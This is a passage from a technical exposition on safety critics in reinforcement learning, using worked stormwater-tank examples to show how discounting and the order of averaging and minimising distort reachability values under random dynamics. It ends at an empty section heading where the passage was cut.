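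Systems 1 and 2 have two-valued margins. For System 1, M is 10 and d is 1, so the threshold for S is 1/11, or about 9.1 percent. With γ = 0.9, S = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is well above the threshold. The formula gives V = 10 × 0.28 − 0.72 = 2.08, as before.

For System 2, M is 1 and d is 2000, so the threshold is 2000/2001, or about 99.95 percent. S is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.9991, or 99.91 percent, which is just below the threshold. V is 0.9991 − 2000 × 0.0009 = −0.8009. The critic accepts a 28 percent chance of safety in one tank and rejects 99.91 percent in the other because the two designers' numbers give different thresholds.

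With margins of 1 and −1, V is 2S − 1 and the threshold is one half. Nakamura and colleagues describe classifier margins, learned from labels, that jump almost directly from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure set. If such a margin settled at 1 and −1 and the dynamics were random, a test of the critic's sign alone would accept any state with a better than even chance of staying safe until T.

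A designer who knows this can choose the level deliberately, as in the Mars landing example. With margins of 1 and −19, V is 20S − 19, which is nonnegative when the failure probability is at most 5 percent. V is −13.4 for System 1 and 0.982 for System 2.

An engineer can also set the level after training, by comparing V with a number c other than zero. *AnySafe* (2025), a paper on changing a robot's safety constraints while it is running, proves that subtracting a constant from the margin before learning is equivalent to learning from the original margin and then using that constant as the threshold. If the margin takes only two values, V ≥ c means S ≥ (c + d)/(M + d). To require an S of at least 95 percent in System 1, the engineer would set c to 9.45. If the margin takes many values, no single c corresponds to a fixed probability.

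### Margins of 1 and 0

Setting M = 1 and d = 0 reduces the formula to V = S, so the critic's value is itself a probability. Each of the four discounted values can be checked directly:

- G is S by definition, since it averages the lowest label up to T.
- For F, take a path that first fails at step k. The recursion gives 0 at the failure, 1 − γ one step earlier, 1 − γ² two steps earlier and 1 − γᵏ at the start. This is the probability that T comes before step k, so averaging over paths gives S.
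- V_out and V_in are both 0 in a failure state. In a safe state, no next value exceeds the present margin of 1, so both equations become V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ E[V(s')]. S satisfies the same equation, because the episode either ends at once, safely, or continues from s'. The contraction argument allows only one solution, so V_out and V_in are both S.

These labels are not strictly margins, because the convention used so far counts a margin of 0 as safe. Their average is never negative, so its sign carries no information. The engineer has to compare V with 1 − δ instead.

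The value is a probability only if the labels are averaged. The worst-case critic of Castellano and colleagues also uses two labels, but it would mark System 2 as unsafe even though System 2's S is 0.9991.

### Two published versions

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give each violation a 1 and each safe state a 0. Their reachability estimation function is the average, over trajectories, of the largest label met along the way, which is the failure probability. Writing ρ for this function and i(s) for the label, the recursion is

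ρ(s) = max{i(s), E[ρ(s')]}.

Moving the average inside the maximum is valid here because every label is 0 or 1, though it normally isn't. If i(s) is 1, the largest label on every trajectory is 1, so both sides equal 1. If i(s) is 0, the present state never affects the maximum, so both sides equal the average of ρ(s').

Without a discount, this recursion has the same defect as the plain safety recursion, because ρ = 1 in every state also solves it. For training, Ganai, Gong and colleagues therefore use max{i(s), γp(s')}, with γ slightly below 1. The solution p is 1 in a violating state and γE[p(s')] elsewhere, which equals 1 − S. For System 1 at γ = 0.9, p is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The later survey by Ganai and colleagues classifies 14 main works in the field and lists only this one as handling stochastic dynamics without a model of the system.

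Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, arrive at S itself. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Their state therefore includes the agent's current beliefs about which task it faces, and the safety probability takes that uncertainty into account. With g equal to 1 in a safe state and 0 in a failure, they define the discounted safety value as

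(1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ g(s₀)g(s₁)…g(sₜ)].

This is the probability that the episode ends before any violation. To prove it, let τ be the time of the first violation and T the time the episode ends. The product up to step t is 1 if τ > t and 0 otherwise, so its average is P(τ > t). The factor (1 − γ)γᵗ is the probability that T = t. Because T is independent of what the system does, the sum over all t is P(τ > T).

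The matching recursion is S(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γg(s)E[S(s')]. It multiplies by g(s) where the safety equation takes a minimum, but the result is the same when labels are 0 or 1 and values lie between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues also prove that the value approaches the probability of never failing as γ approaches 1, though at any fixed γ it can exceed that probability.

Their controller replaces a proposed action with one from a separate safety policy whenever the critic's value is below 1 − δ. They describe δ as a small constant for numerical stability, but it is also the permitted probability of a violation before T. On two simulated running tasks with speed limits, the method kept violations close to zero. A method that limited the expected total cost reduced violations, but not to near zero.

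### What the probability leaves out

S is the same for all states that are equally likely to stay safe, whatever their margins. A tank that always keeps 10 cubic metres free and one that always keeps 5 litres free both have an S of 1. S also doesn't depend on how severe a failure is. System 2 would still have an S of 0.9991 if its cloudburst spilled one litre instead of 2,000 cubic metres.

This makes it harder for a controller to find safer actions. Nakamura and colleagues calculated critics on a grid for a simple simulated car, which avoided the errors of a neural network. With a classifier as the margin, all the actions they sampled had similarly high values. With a smooth margin, about half scored as less safe. They also prove that, in a deterministic system where nearby states do not separate too quickly, the steepness of the value function is at most a fixed multiple of the margin's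 steepness. On a real robot arm, their method completed tasks safely 80 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a filter that switches abruptly to a safety policy, although their method changed the training data as well as the margin.

Random dynamics can restore some of this guidance. If the warehouse robot skids more often at high speed, S falls as speed rises, and a controller can learn to slow down. But when all available actions have the same S, it can't guide the controller's choice between them. In the extreme case described by Jones and colleagues, no policy can meet the requirement, so every policy has a success probability of zero, and maximising that probability may return any of them. Maximising the average score still returns the policy that comes closest to meeting the requirement.

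Ganai, Gong and colleagues deal with this by training a second critic on the discounted sum of violation sizes. The controller uses the estimated failure probability p to weight reducing that sum against earning reward. When they replaced the sum with the largest single violation, the total size of the violations became very high. They attribute this partly to a weaker learning signal, because a policy can reduce every violation except the largest without changing the maximum.

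## Why the order of averaging and taking the minimum changes the value

On the wet floor and in Systems 1 to 3, the margin never rose, and the four discounted values G, F, V_out and V_in always agreed. Real margins can also rise, as when a robot backs away from a wall or a pump empties a tank. The four values can then differ so much that some are positive and others negative.

### Two critics that disagree about the same tank

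System 4 is a stormwater tank with 1 cubic metre of room left. With probability 0.4, a pump drains the tank before the next storm, and 5 cubic metres then stay free. With probability 0.6, the storm comes first and the tank overflows by 1 cubic metre. Both outcomes are absorbing, and γ is again 0.9.

If the pump is in time, the lowest margin on the trajectory is the starting margin of 1, because the 5 comes later and is higher. The expected minimum margin is therefore

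U = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

The discounted values are:

- V_out = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × min{1, 5} + 0.6 × min{1, −1}) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.08.
- V_in = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−1)} = 0.1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1.4} = 1.
- For G, the episode ends at the start with probability 0.1, when the lowest margin is 1. Otherwise the lowest margin averages −0.2, so G = 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08.
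- F scores the safe path at 1 and the failing path at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = −0.08.

A critic that learns V_out rejects this tank, while one that learns V_in accepts it. V_in is also at its maximum here, because neither equation can give a state a value above its own margin. A tank certain to keep its 1 cubic metre forever would have the same V_in.

V_out reduces the 5 to 1 before averaging. V_in averages first, so the full 5 raises the average to 1.4, and the comparison with the present margin comes too late to remove the excess. The fault in System 1 was different. There, 10 was the lowest margin on the safe trajectories, and averaging let it offset the failures. In System 4, no trajectory has a lowest margin of 5, so the 5 should not affect the value.

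V_in can equal 1, its highest possible value, even when the failure probability is much higher than 60 percent. If the tank overflows by 1 cubic metre with probability p and otherwise ends up with M cubic metres free, V_in is 1 whenever the average, (1 − p)M − p, is at least 1. For p = 0.99, M = 199 is just enough, because the average is 1.99 − 0.99 = 1. U is then −0.98 and V_out is −0.782, and neither would change if M were larger.

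### Jensen's inequality for the minimum

The general fact behind System 4 is Jensen's inequality. For a fixed number c and a random number X, it reads

E[min{c, X}] ≤ min{c, E[X]}.

For every value of X, min{c, X} is at most c and at most X. Its average is therefore at most c and at most E[X], so E[min{c, X}] ≤ min{c, E[X]}.

The gap between min{c, E[X]} and E[min{c, X}] is the smaller of the excess and the shortfall. The excess is the average amount by which X exceeds c, and the shortfall is the average amount by which X falls below c, with each counted as zero when X is on the other side of c. The gap has this size because E[min{c, X}] equals both c minus the shortfall and E[X] minus the excess.

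In System 4, c is the present margin of 1. The excess is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and the shortfall is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the gap is the smaller of the two, 1.2. The equations multiply this gap by γ, which gives 1.08, the exact difference between V_in and V_out.

The gap is zero if X never exceeds c or never falls below c. This is why the earlier systems showed no disagreement and why the gaps between the discounted values vanish when every margin is 1 or 0.

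### The chain of inequalities

For a fixed policy and every state s, the quantities defined so far always come in the same order:

R ≤ U ≤ G ≤ F ≤ V_out ≤ V_in ≤ l(s).

The proof needs an argument about monotone updates as well as Jensen's inequality. Jensen's inequality compares only one round of the two equations, but V_out and V_in also differ at the next states and at the states after those.

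An update B is monotone if raising the values it starts from never lowers its result. All the updates here are monotone, because raising a next value cannot lower an average or a minimum. Suppose some function W satisfies W ≤ BW in every state. Applying B to both sides gives BW ≤ B(BW), and continuing in this way gives a sequence that never falls:

W ≤ BW ≤ B(BW) ≤ …

Because B is also a contraction, the sequence converges to the unique solution of B's equation, so W is at most that solution. To show that one value is at most another, it is enough to show that one update does not lower the first.

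The six links are then:

- **R ≤ U.** No trajectory that can occur has a minimum margin below R, so the average minimum margin is not below R either.
- **U ≤ G.** On each trajectory, G uses the lowest margin up to time T and U uses the lowest margin of all. A minimum over fewer states cannot be lower.
- **G ≤ F.** Fix one trajectory, so that only the end time is random, and let g be the lowest margin averaged over end times. With probability 1 − γ the episode ends at once and the lowest margin is l(s₀). With probability γ it continues, and the lowest margin is the smaller of l(s₀) and X, where X is the lowest margin from s₁ to the end. The average of X is the value of g for the rest of the trajectory, because the chance of continuing is the same at every step. By Jensen's inequality, g is at most (1 − γ) l(s₀) + γ min{l(s₀), E[X]}. This is one round of the discounted safety equation along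 the trajectory, so g is at most the value that F gives that trajectory. Averaging over trajectories gives G ≤ F.
- **F ≤ V_out.** Let f be the value that F gives to the trajectory from s' onward. Then F(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ E[min{l(s), f}]. Once s' is known, f is still random, and its average is F(s'). Jensen's inequality, applied separately for each s', shows that F(s) is at most (1 − γ) l(s) + γ E[min{l(s), F(s')}]. This is one round of the update for V_out.
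- **V_out ≤ V_in.** Jensen's inequality over the next states shows that V_out is at most one round of the update for V_in.
- **V_in ≤ l(s).** V_in is a weighted average of l(s) and a number that is at most l(s).

In the order G, F, V_out, V_in, each quantity averages over one more thing than the previous one before taking the minimum. F averages over the end time, V_out also averages over everything after the next state, and V_in averages over the next state as well. Each extra average can raise the value but never lowers it, so averaging too early can make a state look safer than it is.

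### Why sampled next states do not cure the problem

A critic that trains on sampled next states approaches V_out, which had the right sign in System 4. System 5 delays the same random event by one step and shows that critics with the average outside the minimum can also have a problem.

The tank again starts with 1 cubic metre of room (state a). This time the pump always works, and the tank moves to a margin of 5 (state b). Then comes the storm. With probability 0.4 the tank keeps its 5 cubic metres, and with probability 0.6 it overflows by 1. Working backwards with γ = 0.9:

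- V_out(b) = 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−1)) = 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76.
- V_out(a) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, 1.76} = 1.

V_in has the same two values. The chance of failure is still 60 percent and U is still −0.2, because the lowest margin is 1 on the safe trajectory and −1 on the failing one.

The episode ends in a with probability 0.1 or in b with probability 0.09, and in both cases the lowest margin so far is 1. With probability 0.81 it lasts until after the storm, when the lowest margin averages −0.2, so G = 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × (−0.2) = 0.028. Under F, the failing path scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.4 from b and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.26 from a. The safe path scores 1, so F = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.26) = 0.244.

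| | System 4 | System 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 60% | 60% |
| R | −1 | −1 |
| U | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| G | −0.08 | 0.028 |
| F | −0.08 | 0.244 |
| V_out | −0.08 | 1 |
| V_in | 1 | 1 |

A learner in state a observes only one next state, b, so it has nothing left to average there. The average that causes the problem is already part of V_out(b). For a tank that starts with 5 cubic metres of room, 1.76 is the correct expected margin. For a tank that has just passed through a margin of 1, the 5 should count only as 1, but the single number stored for b does not reflect that earlier margin.

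Raising the discount factor does not correct V_out either. V_out(b) equals 5 − 3.6γ, which is never below 1.4, so V_out(a) is 1 for every γ. At γ = 0.99, G is about −0.18 and F about −0.15, and both approach U as γ approaches 1. Discounting makes G and F positive in System 5 at γ = 0.9, but V_out is wrong because of the order of averaging and taking the minimum.

### An opponent who cannot see the future

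There is a useful way to describe what V_in computes. Without discounting, its equation is

V(s) = min{l(s), E[V(s')]}.

The equation describes an optimal stopping problem. An opponent watches the tank and may stop the clock once, at any moment. The score is the margin at that moment, and the opponent wants it to be as low as possible. In state s, stopping gives l(s) and waiting gives E[V(s')] on average, so the opponent picks the smaller, as the equation does. With γ = 1 the equation has more than one solution, as the parked robot example showed, and the lowest average score the opponent can achieve is the largest of them. The discounted V_in approaches that score as γ approaches 1.

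The opponent has to decide when to stop without knowing what comes next. U corresponds to a second opponent, who sees the whole trajectory before picking its lowest point. In System 4, the first opponent can stop at once for a score of 1 or wait for an average of 1.4, so it stops at once. The second waits only on the trajectories that are going to fail, scoring −1 on those and 1 on the others, for an average of −0.2. This is 1.2 lower than the first opponent's score because the second opponent sees the trajectory in advance.

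Researchers who study optimal stopping compare these two opponents directly and call the one with foresight a prophet. In *Minimization Prophet Inequality with Bounded Costs*, Li and Wu (2026) study a buyer who sees prices one at a time and must accept one of them. They describe an example by Esfandiari and colleagues with two prices. The first is 1, and the second is 1/ε with a small probability ε and 0 otherwise, so its average is also 1. On average, the buyer cannot pay less than 1 under any rule for accepting prices, but the prophet pays only ε.

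This is System 4 in another form. When ε = 0.01, the prices are 1, then 100 or 0. Doubling each price and subtracting 1 gives margins of 1, then 199 or −1, as in the version of System 4 with a 99 percent failure probability. The same change turns the buyer's expected price of 1 into V_in = 1 and the prophet's expected price of 0.01 into U = −0.98.

A simple rule for picking the highest of several independent values secures at least half of the prophet's average. The example shows that no such fixed ratio is possible when the aim is to pick the lowest value. Li and Wu obtain a guarantee by limiting the range. If independent prices lie between 1 and b, a single-threshold rule pays at most 2√b times as much as the prophet. This doesn't help much with safety margins, because successive margins are rarely independent and a ratio between positive prices doesn't show whether a margin is above or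 below zero.

The stopping problem also appears in work on safety critics. Rao and colleagues use it to derive an objective for their joint value, which combines task reward with a V_in-type safety value. They liken the stopping time to a safety inspector. V_in would suit a system where harm occurs only at a moment someone must choose in advance. But a tank overflows whether or not anyone predicted the storm, so the relevant margin is the lowest one, identified in hindsight.

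### Does the recursion return the expected maximum cost?

The survey by Ganai and colleagues states that the undiscounted safety recursion, when used with random dynamics or a random policy, returns the expected maximum cost along a trajectory. If cost were the margin with its sign reversed, this claim would mean that the recursion returns U. Systems 4 and 5 would then refute the claim, since the recursion can return 1 where U is −0.2.

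However, the survey uses a cost that is zero in every safe state and positive only in a violation, and with that cost neither system is a counterexample. In both, the largest cost is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.6, and the recursion also gives 0.6. The spare 5 cubic metres count as zero, so they cannot offset a violation.

A fair test therefore needs a trajectory with more than one violation. Suppose a tank has just overflowed by 1 cubic metre. A pump then drains it, and in the next storm it overflows by 2 cubic metres with probability 0.4 and stays safe otherwise. The costs are 1, then 0, then 2 or 0. The expected maximum cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The recursion gives the drained tank a value of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the starting state a value of max{1, 0.8} = 1. The survey defines the recursion for a single next state, so when next states are random, the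 average could go inside or outside the maximum. Both choices give 1 here.

So the statement is false in general, even for the survey's own kind of cost. By Jensen's inequality, the recursion gives a lower bound on the expected maximum cost, so it can understate how bad the worst violation will be. It still correctly distinguishes zero from positive values. An average of nonnegative costs is zero only if all of them are zero, so if the calculation starts from the present costs, the result is zero exactly when the system cannot reach a violation. This does not hold for a signed margin, because positive values can offset negative ones in the average.

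The same error can reverse a choice between two policies. *To the Max* gives an example with rewards, where a higher maximum is better. Both policies first receive 6. With equal probability, one then receives 12 or 0, and the other receives 9 or 7. The expected maximum is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second. The recursion takes the maximum of 6 and the average second reward, which gives 6 for the first policy and 8 for the second, so it selects the wrong policy.

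*To the Max* traces the error to a 2006 paper by Quah and Quek, which swapped the average and the maximum in a derivation. According to *To the Max*, the methods of Fisac and colleagues and of Hsu and colleagues apply only to deterministic systems and policies.

### Carrying the lowest margin so far

System 5 also suggests the repair. The value of b should depend on whether the tank has already been down to 1, so the critic needs that information as an input. Let m be the lowest margin met before the present state, and let m' = min{m, l(s)} be the lowest margin including it. Define G(s, m) as the average of the lowest margin up to the random end time T, counting m as well. It satisfies

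G(s, m) = (1 − γ) m' + γ E[G(s', m')].

With probability 1 − γ the episode ends in s, and the lowest margin is m' = min(m, l(s)). With probability γ it continues from s' with m' carried forward. The minimum now applies only to m and l(s), which are already known. The future value enters only through an average, so the equation is linear in G and there is no Jensen gap. The update is a contraction with factor γ, because the term (1 − γ)m' cancels when we compare two estimates of G. The equation's only solution is therefore G itself. Setting m = l(s) scores a state by its future alone.

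For System 5 at γ = 0.9, m' is 1 both in a and in b. The two absorbing outcomes have values of 1 and −1, since a tank that has been down to 1 cannot score higher than 1 afterwards. Then

- G(b, 1) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1)) = 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08.
- G(a, 1) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.08) = 0.028.

This matches the value of G found earlier by averaging over end times. For a tank that starts in b with 5 cubic metres, the same equation gives G(b, 5) = 1.76. The original critic stored only 1.76 and used it where −0.08 was needed.

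With the repair, the table of values for a system with n states can grow to n² entries, and a neural network needs one more input. G is still an average, so it has all the weaknesses shown in Systems 1 to 3, and its value for System 1 is still 2.08.

Several groups have found this fix. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, plan routes for a robot that should keep its largest single cost low. They use Jensen's inequality to show that the expected largest cost in one state cannot be computed from the expected largest costs in the next states alone. They then add the largest cost so far to the state and get a linear recursion like the one above, with a maximum in place of the minimum. In a simulated grid where every state cost 20 except two gateways, which cost 90 and 30, the planned route went through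 the one that cost 30.

Zhang and colleagues' robot chooses its own actions, and their equation has no discount. Once the robot has incurred a cost of 30, further steps that cost 30 or less do not raise its maximum cost, so it may circle forever to avoid a higher-cost step on the way to its goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a limit on the number of steps and a large penalty for missing the goal. The problem does not arise with a fixed policy and γ below 1.

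*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply the repair with standard learning algorithms. For a minimum, the method adds the lowest reward so far to the state and replaces each reward after the first with the change it makes to that minimum, which is negative or zero. The new rewards add up to the lowest original reward, so any algorithm that maximises their expected sum also maximises the expected minimum.

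They show why the extra information matters with a two-step example. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The aim is a high expected minimum of the two rewards:

- After a first reward of 1, the gamble gives an average minimum of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the certain reward gives 0, so the agent should gamble.
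- After a first reward of −1, the minimum can be no higher than −1. The gamble gives −1.1 on average and the certain reward gives −1, so the agent should decline.

An agent that remembers the lowest reward follows this rule and averages (0.7 − 1)/2 = −0.15. An earlier method by Cui and Yu, which does not remember it, always takes the certain reward and gets −0.5. An agent that always gambled would average (0.7 − 1.1)/2 = −0.2 without remembering anything. Memory therefore accounts for 0.05 of the 0.35 difference between the first agent and the earlier method, and the other 0.3 comes from the low value that the earlier method gives the gamble.

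Nägele and colleagues also trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft in random wind. Agents penalised for their highest speed consistently found a better balance between a good landing and a low top speed than agents penalised for the sum of their squared speeds. In some other tasks, with episodes of many hundreds of steps, their method learned slowly at first.

### Training on whole trajectories

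Another way to avoid averaging too early is to take the minimum over many observed margins before using any learned value. *λ-Reachability* does this for humanoid robots. In terms of margins, its training target for a state is the lowest of the next n observed margins, starting with the present one. It draws n at random, with probability (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ that n = k, so a λ closer to 1 gives longer stretches of trajectory on average. With probability δⁿ, the minimum also includes the learned value of the state reached after n steps. The constant δ is below 1, which makes the update a contraction.

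The paper proves that the learned value approaches the undiscounted safety value as λ approaches 1. The proof assumes a monotone update and a known future trajectory. Under random dynamics there is no single future trajectory, but the argument used for the chain shows what the learned value converges to.

Call the learned value L. Each target is at most the lowest of the n observed margins. Since n − 1 has the same distribution as the end time T when γ = λ, L is at most G calculated with γ = λ. In the other direction, Jensen's inequality shows that one round of the update does not lower U, so U is at most L. Together,

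U ≤ L ≤ G (with γ = λ).

As λ approaches 1, G approaches U, and L must too. Under noise, the whole-trajectory targets therefore average to the expected minimum margin U. This removes the error of V_out, but U is still an average, not a safety probability.

In System 5 with λ = δ = 0.99, L is about −0.188, between U = −0.2 and G = −0.176. With λ = 0.5, L is about 0.41. With λ = 0, every target uses only the present margin and the value of the next state, and L is 1, the same as V_out.

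The paper's experiments show a similar pattern. They tested critics on a simulated humanoid that random pushes could knock off balance. Among states that led to a fall, the critic with λ = 0.99 classified 0.21 percent as safe, compared with 47 percent for λ = 0 and 49 percent for a critic trained with the one-step discounted equation. Averaging too early would also produce errors in this direction, but *λ-Reachability* attributes the difference to the slow spread of information, because a one-step update carries information about a failure back by only one state at a time. The tests did not separate the two causes.

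The advantage of long stretches was smaller on a real robot that people pushed. The critic with λ = 0.99 classified 20.3 percent of the states that led to a failure as safe, compared with 18.8 percent for λ = 0.5 and 45.2 percent for the one-step discounted critic. The paper suggests that a critic trained on long simulated trajectories relies on the future being predictable, which it rarely is with a real robot's noisy sensor readings.

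## How discounting hides late and repeated failures

In System 5, discounting at γ = 0.9 made both G and F positive although U was −0.2. Discounting can have the same effect in a system with no randomness if the failure is far enough in the future.

### A certain failure with a positive value

System 6 is a stormwater tank with room for 1 more cubic metre of water. At step N, a gate on a timer opens and permanently overfills the tank by 1 cubic metre. The margin is therefore 1 at steps 0 to N − 1 and −1 from step N onward.

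Let Vₖ be the value k steps before the failure, so V₀ = −1. Until the failure, the next value is always below the present margin of 1, and the discounted safety equation becomes

Vₖ = (1 − γ) + γVₖ₋₁, or 1 − Vₖ = γ(1 − Vₖ₋₁).

The gap between 1 and the value is 2 at the failure and shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back. At the start, the value is therefore

V = 1 − 2γᴺ.

All four discounted values agree here. For γ = 0.99 and N = 100, V is 1 − 2 × 0.366 = 0.268, although failure is certain and both U and R are −1. V is positive when N is at least 69, or at least 693 if γ is 0.999. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, these are delays of about 1.4 and 14 seconds.

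A deeper failure keeps the value negative up to a larger N, but not much larger. For an overflow of depth d, the value is 1 − (1 + d)γᴺ. At γ = 0.99, the value is positive from N = 757 onward even for an overflow of 2,000 cubic metres.

The error comes from the random end time. With probability 1 − γᴺ, or 0.634 in the example, the episode ends before the gate opens. The equation then assigns the tank its margin of 1, as if it had stayed safe forever.

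### A small risk at every step

System 7 also starts with a margin of 1. At each step there is a 0.5 percent chance that a drain blocks and the tank overflows by 1 cubic metre for good. Let h be this chance, called the hazard, and let d again be the depth of the failure. While the tank is working, its value satisfies

V = (1 − γ) + γ[(1 − h)V − hd],

which gives

V = (1 − γ − γhd)/(1 − γ + γh).

At γ = 0.99, V is 0.00505/0.01495 = 0.338, and the discounted safety probability S is 0.01/0.01495 = 0.669. Yet the tank has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of failing within 1,000 steps, and it is certain to fail eventually. The episode lasts 99 further steps on average and the tank survives for about 200, so the episode usually ends before the tank fails.

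The value is positive whenever

hd < (1 − γ)/γ.

The left side is the expected overflow per step, and the right side is 1 divided by the average number of further steps. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.0101, so a critic that checks only the sign of V accepts a 1 percent chance of a 1-cubic-metre overflow at every step.

Requiring S to be at least 0.95 would reject both tanks, since S is 0.634 for System 6 and 0.669 for System 7. But a version of System 7 with a hazard below about 0.05 percent would meet the requirement even though it would eventually fail. S does limit the failure probability over a fixed number of steps.

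### What a higher discount factor fixes

The table shows the discounted value as γ approaches 1.

| γ | System 6, N = 100 | System 7 | System 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 1.288 |
| 0.999 | −0.810 | −0.666 | 1.209 |
| 0.9999 | −0.980 | −0.961 | 1.201 |
| Limit as γ → 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.2 |
| Probability of eventual failure | 100% | 100% | 80% |

As γ rises, the random end time T tends to come later, and the lowest margin up to T approaches the lowest margin of the whole trajectory, so G approaches U. Raising γ therefore corrects G in Systems 6 and 7, where U is −1, but cannot correct it in System 1, where U itself is 1.2. It also cannot correct V_out in System 5, which is 1 for every γ.

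A higher γ also slows learning. Cutting an initial error to a hundredth of its size takes 44 rounds of updating at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. Hsu and colleagues found that when γ started as high as 0.99, training converged extremely slowly and the network did not learn the value function well. In some experiments they instead started γ at 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 after every 5% of training, up to a maximum γ of 0.999999. Even with γ at 0.999999, System 6 would have a positive value if its failure were about 693,000 steps away.

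### Why no single discount factor is enough

The value of System 7 depends on h and γ only through r = γh/(1 − γ), which is the hazard multiplied by the average number of further steps:

V = (1 − rd)/(1 + r).

For a given tank, r grows without bound as γ approaches 1, and V approaches −d. If γ is fixed and the hazard shrinks towards zero, so does r, and V approaches 1. The result is therefore −d or 1, depending on which limit is taken first.

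For every fixed γ, the test therefore gives the wrong answer for some hazard. With d = 1 and h = (1 − γ)/(2γ), r is 1/2 and V is 1/3. At γ = 0.9999, this hazard is about one failure in 20,000 steps. For each tank of this kind, some γ gives the value the right sign, but no single γ below 1 works for all of them. An engineer who knew the smallest possible hazard could choose γ accordingly, but safety critics are often needed because nobody has measured the hazards.

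Eventual failure may be too strict a standard. A tank with a hazard of one in a billion per step is also certain to fail eventually, and few people would reject it for that reason. A limited horizon makes sense for a machine with a limited service life, but the horizon should depend on how long the machine will be used. If System 7 runs for 20 steps, it fails with probability 9.5 percent, which some users might accept. If it runs for 1,000 steps, failure is almost certain, yet at γ = 0.99 its value is 0.338 in both cases.

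### Making early endings count against the system

The discounted reach-avoid equation of Hsu and colleagues errs in the opposite direction. It asks whether a system can reach a target without failing first. Let t(s) be a target margin that is zero or more inside the target and negative outside it. For a fixed policy, and with positive values meaning success, the equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{t(s), l(s)} + γ min{l(s), max{t(s), V(s')}}.

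If the episode ends now, the score is min{t(s), l(s)}, which is negative unless the system is already safely in the target. If it continues, the maximum allows a later arrival to raise the score. An early ending can therefore only lower the value, whereas it can only raise the value in the safety-only equation. Hsu and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system, the system can succeed from every accepted state. The set of accepted states never shrinks as γ rises, and under mild conditions it approaches the full set of states from which the system can succeed.

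Suppose a robot is certain to reach its charging dock safely after N steps. Its safety margin is always 1, and its target margin is −1 until it arrives and 1 afterwards. Its value is 2γᴺ − 1, the negative of System 6's. For γ = 0.99 and N = 100 this is −0.268, so the critic rejects a robot that is certain to succeed. This error rules out a usable route, but it does not approve one that fails.

The proof does not cover random dynamics, where averaging can again let successes offset failures. Suppose a system starts outside the target with a target margin of −1 and a safety margin of 10. It reaches the target for good with probability 0.2, making both margins 10, and fails for good with probability 0.8, making both −1. At γ = 0.9 the value is −0.1 + 0.9 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.98, which is positive despite the 80 percent chance of failure.

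Neural networks also add their own errors. For a simulated lunar lander, Hsu and colleagues report a false-success rate of 20 percent. In their car experiments, they avoided false successes by simulating the learned policy from each state before accepting it. This works if the simulator is accurate and the dynamics are deterministic. System 7 is random, so a single simulated run of 100 steps would contain no failure 61 percent of the time.

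### Keeping the exact safe set

Another approach is to discount in a way that never changes a sign. El-Hajj and colleagues multiply each margin by a positive discount before taking the minimum. In discrete steps and for a fixed policy, their value is

V(s) = min{l(s₀), γl(s₁), γ²l(s₂), …},

which satisfies V(s) = min{l(s), γV(s')}. The update is still a contraction. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign, so V is negative exactly when the trajectory contains a failure. In System 6 the value is −γᴺ, which is −0.366 for γ = 0.99 and N = 100. A late failure still loses weight, but the equation does not replace that weight with credit for the present margin.

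The drawback is that distant positive margins shrink towards zero, so over an unlimited horizon every safe state has a value of 0, however large its margin. Akametalu and colleagues avoided this by subtracting an upper bound before discounting.

*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted sum instead of a minimum. For safety problems, each safe state adds zero and each failure state adds a negative amount. The sum also preserves the exact set, and standard reinforcement learning can use it directly because it is an ordinary sum. If each step in failure adds −1, System 6 scores −γᴺ/(1 − γ), or −36.6 in the same example.

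This value is also zero for every safe state, which makes the boundary of the safe set hard to find numerically. Solanki and colleagues could not extract it directly from the computed values, so they displayed the contour from a conventional calculation instead. In a separate test, their neural network differed from a reference solution by 0.02 on average and by 0.10 at most. With the discount used in that test, System 6 would have a value of −e^(−0.05N). From N = 77 onward, this is closer to zero than the average error, so a late failure could go unnoticed.

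Both papers prove their results for deterministic systems and leave random dynamics to future work. If we extend El-Hajj and colleagues' equation by averaging over next states, no state can have a positive value, so good outcomes cannot offset failures. At γ = 0.9, System 1 would score 0.9 × 0.8 × (−1) = −0.72. System 3, with a 1 percent chance of failure, would also score below zero, at −0.009. The value would be negative whenever failure was possible, however unlikely, so its sign would give the worst-case reading and could not express a chance constraint.

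### Long-run safety without a discount

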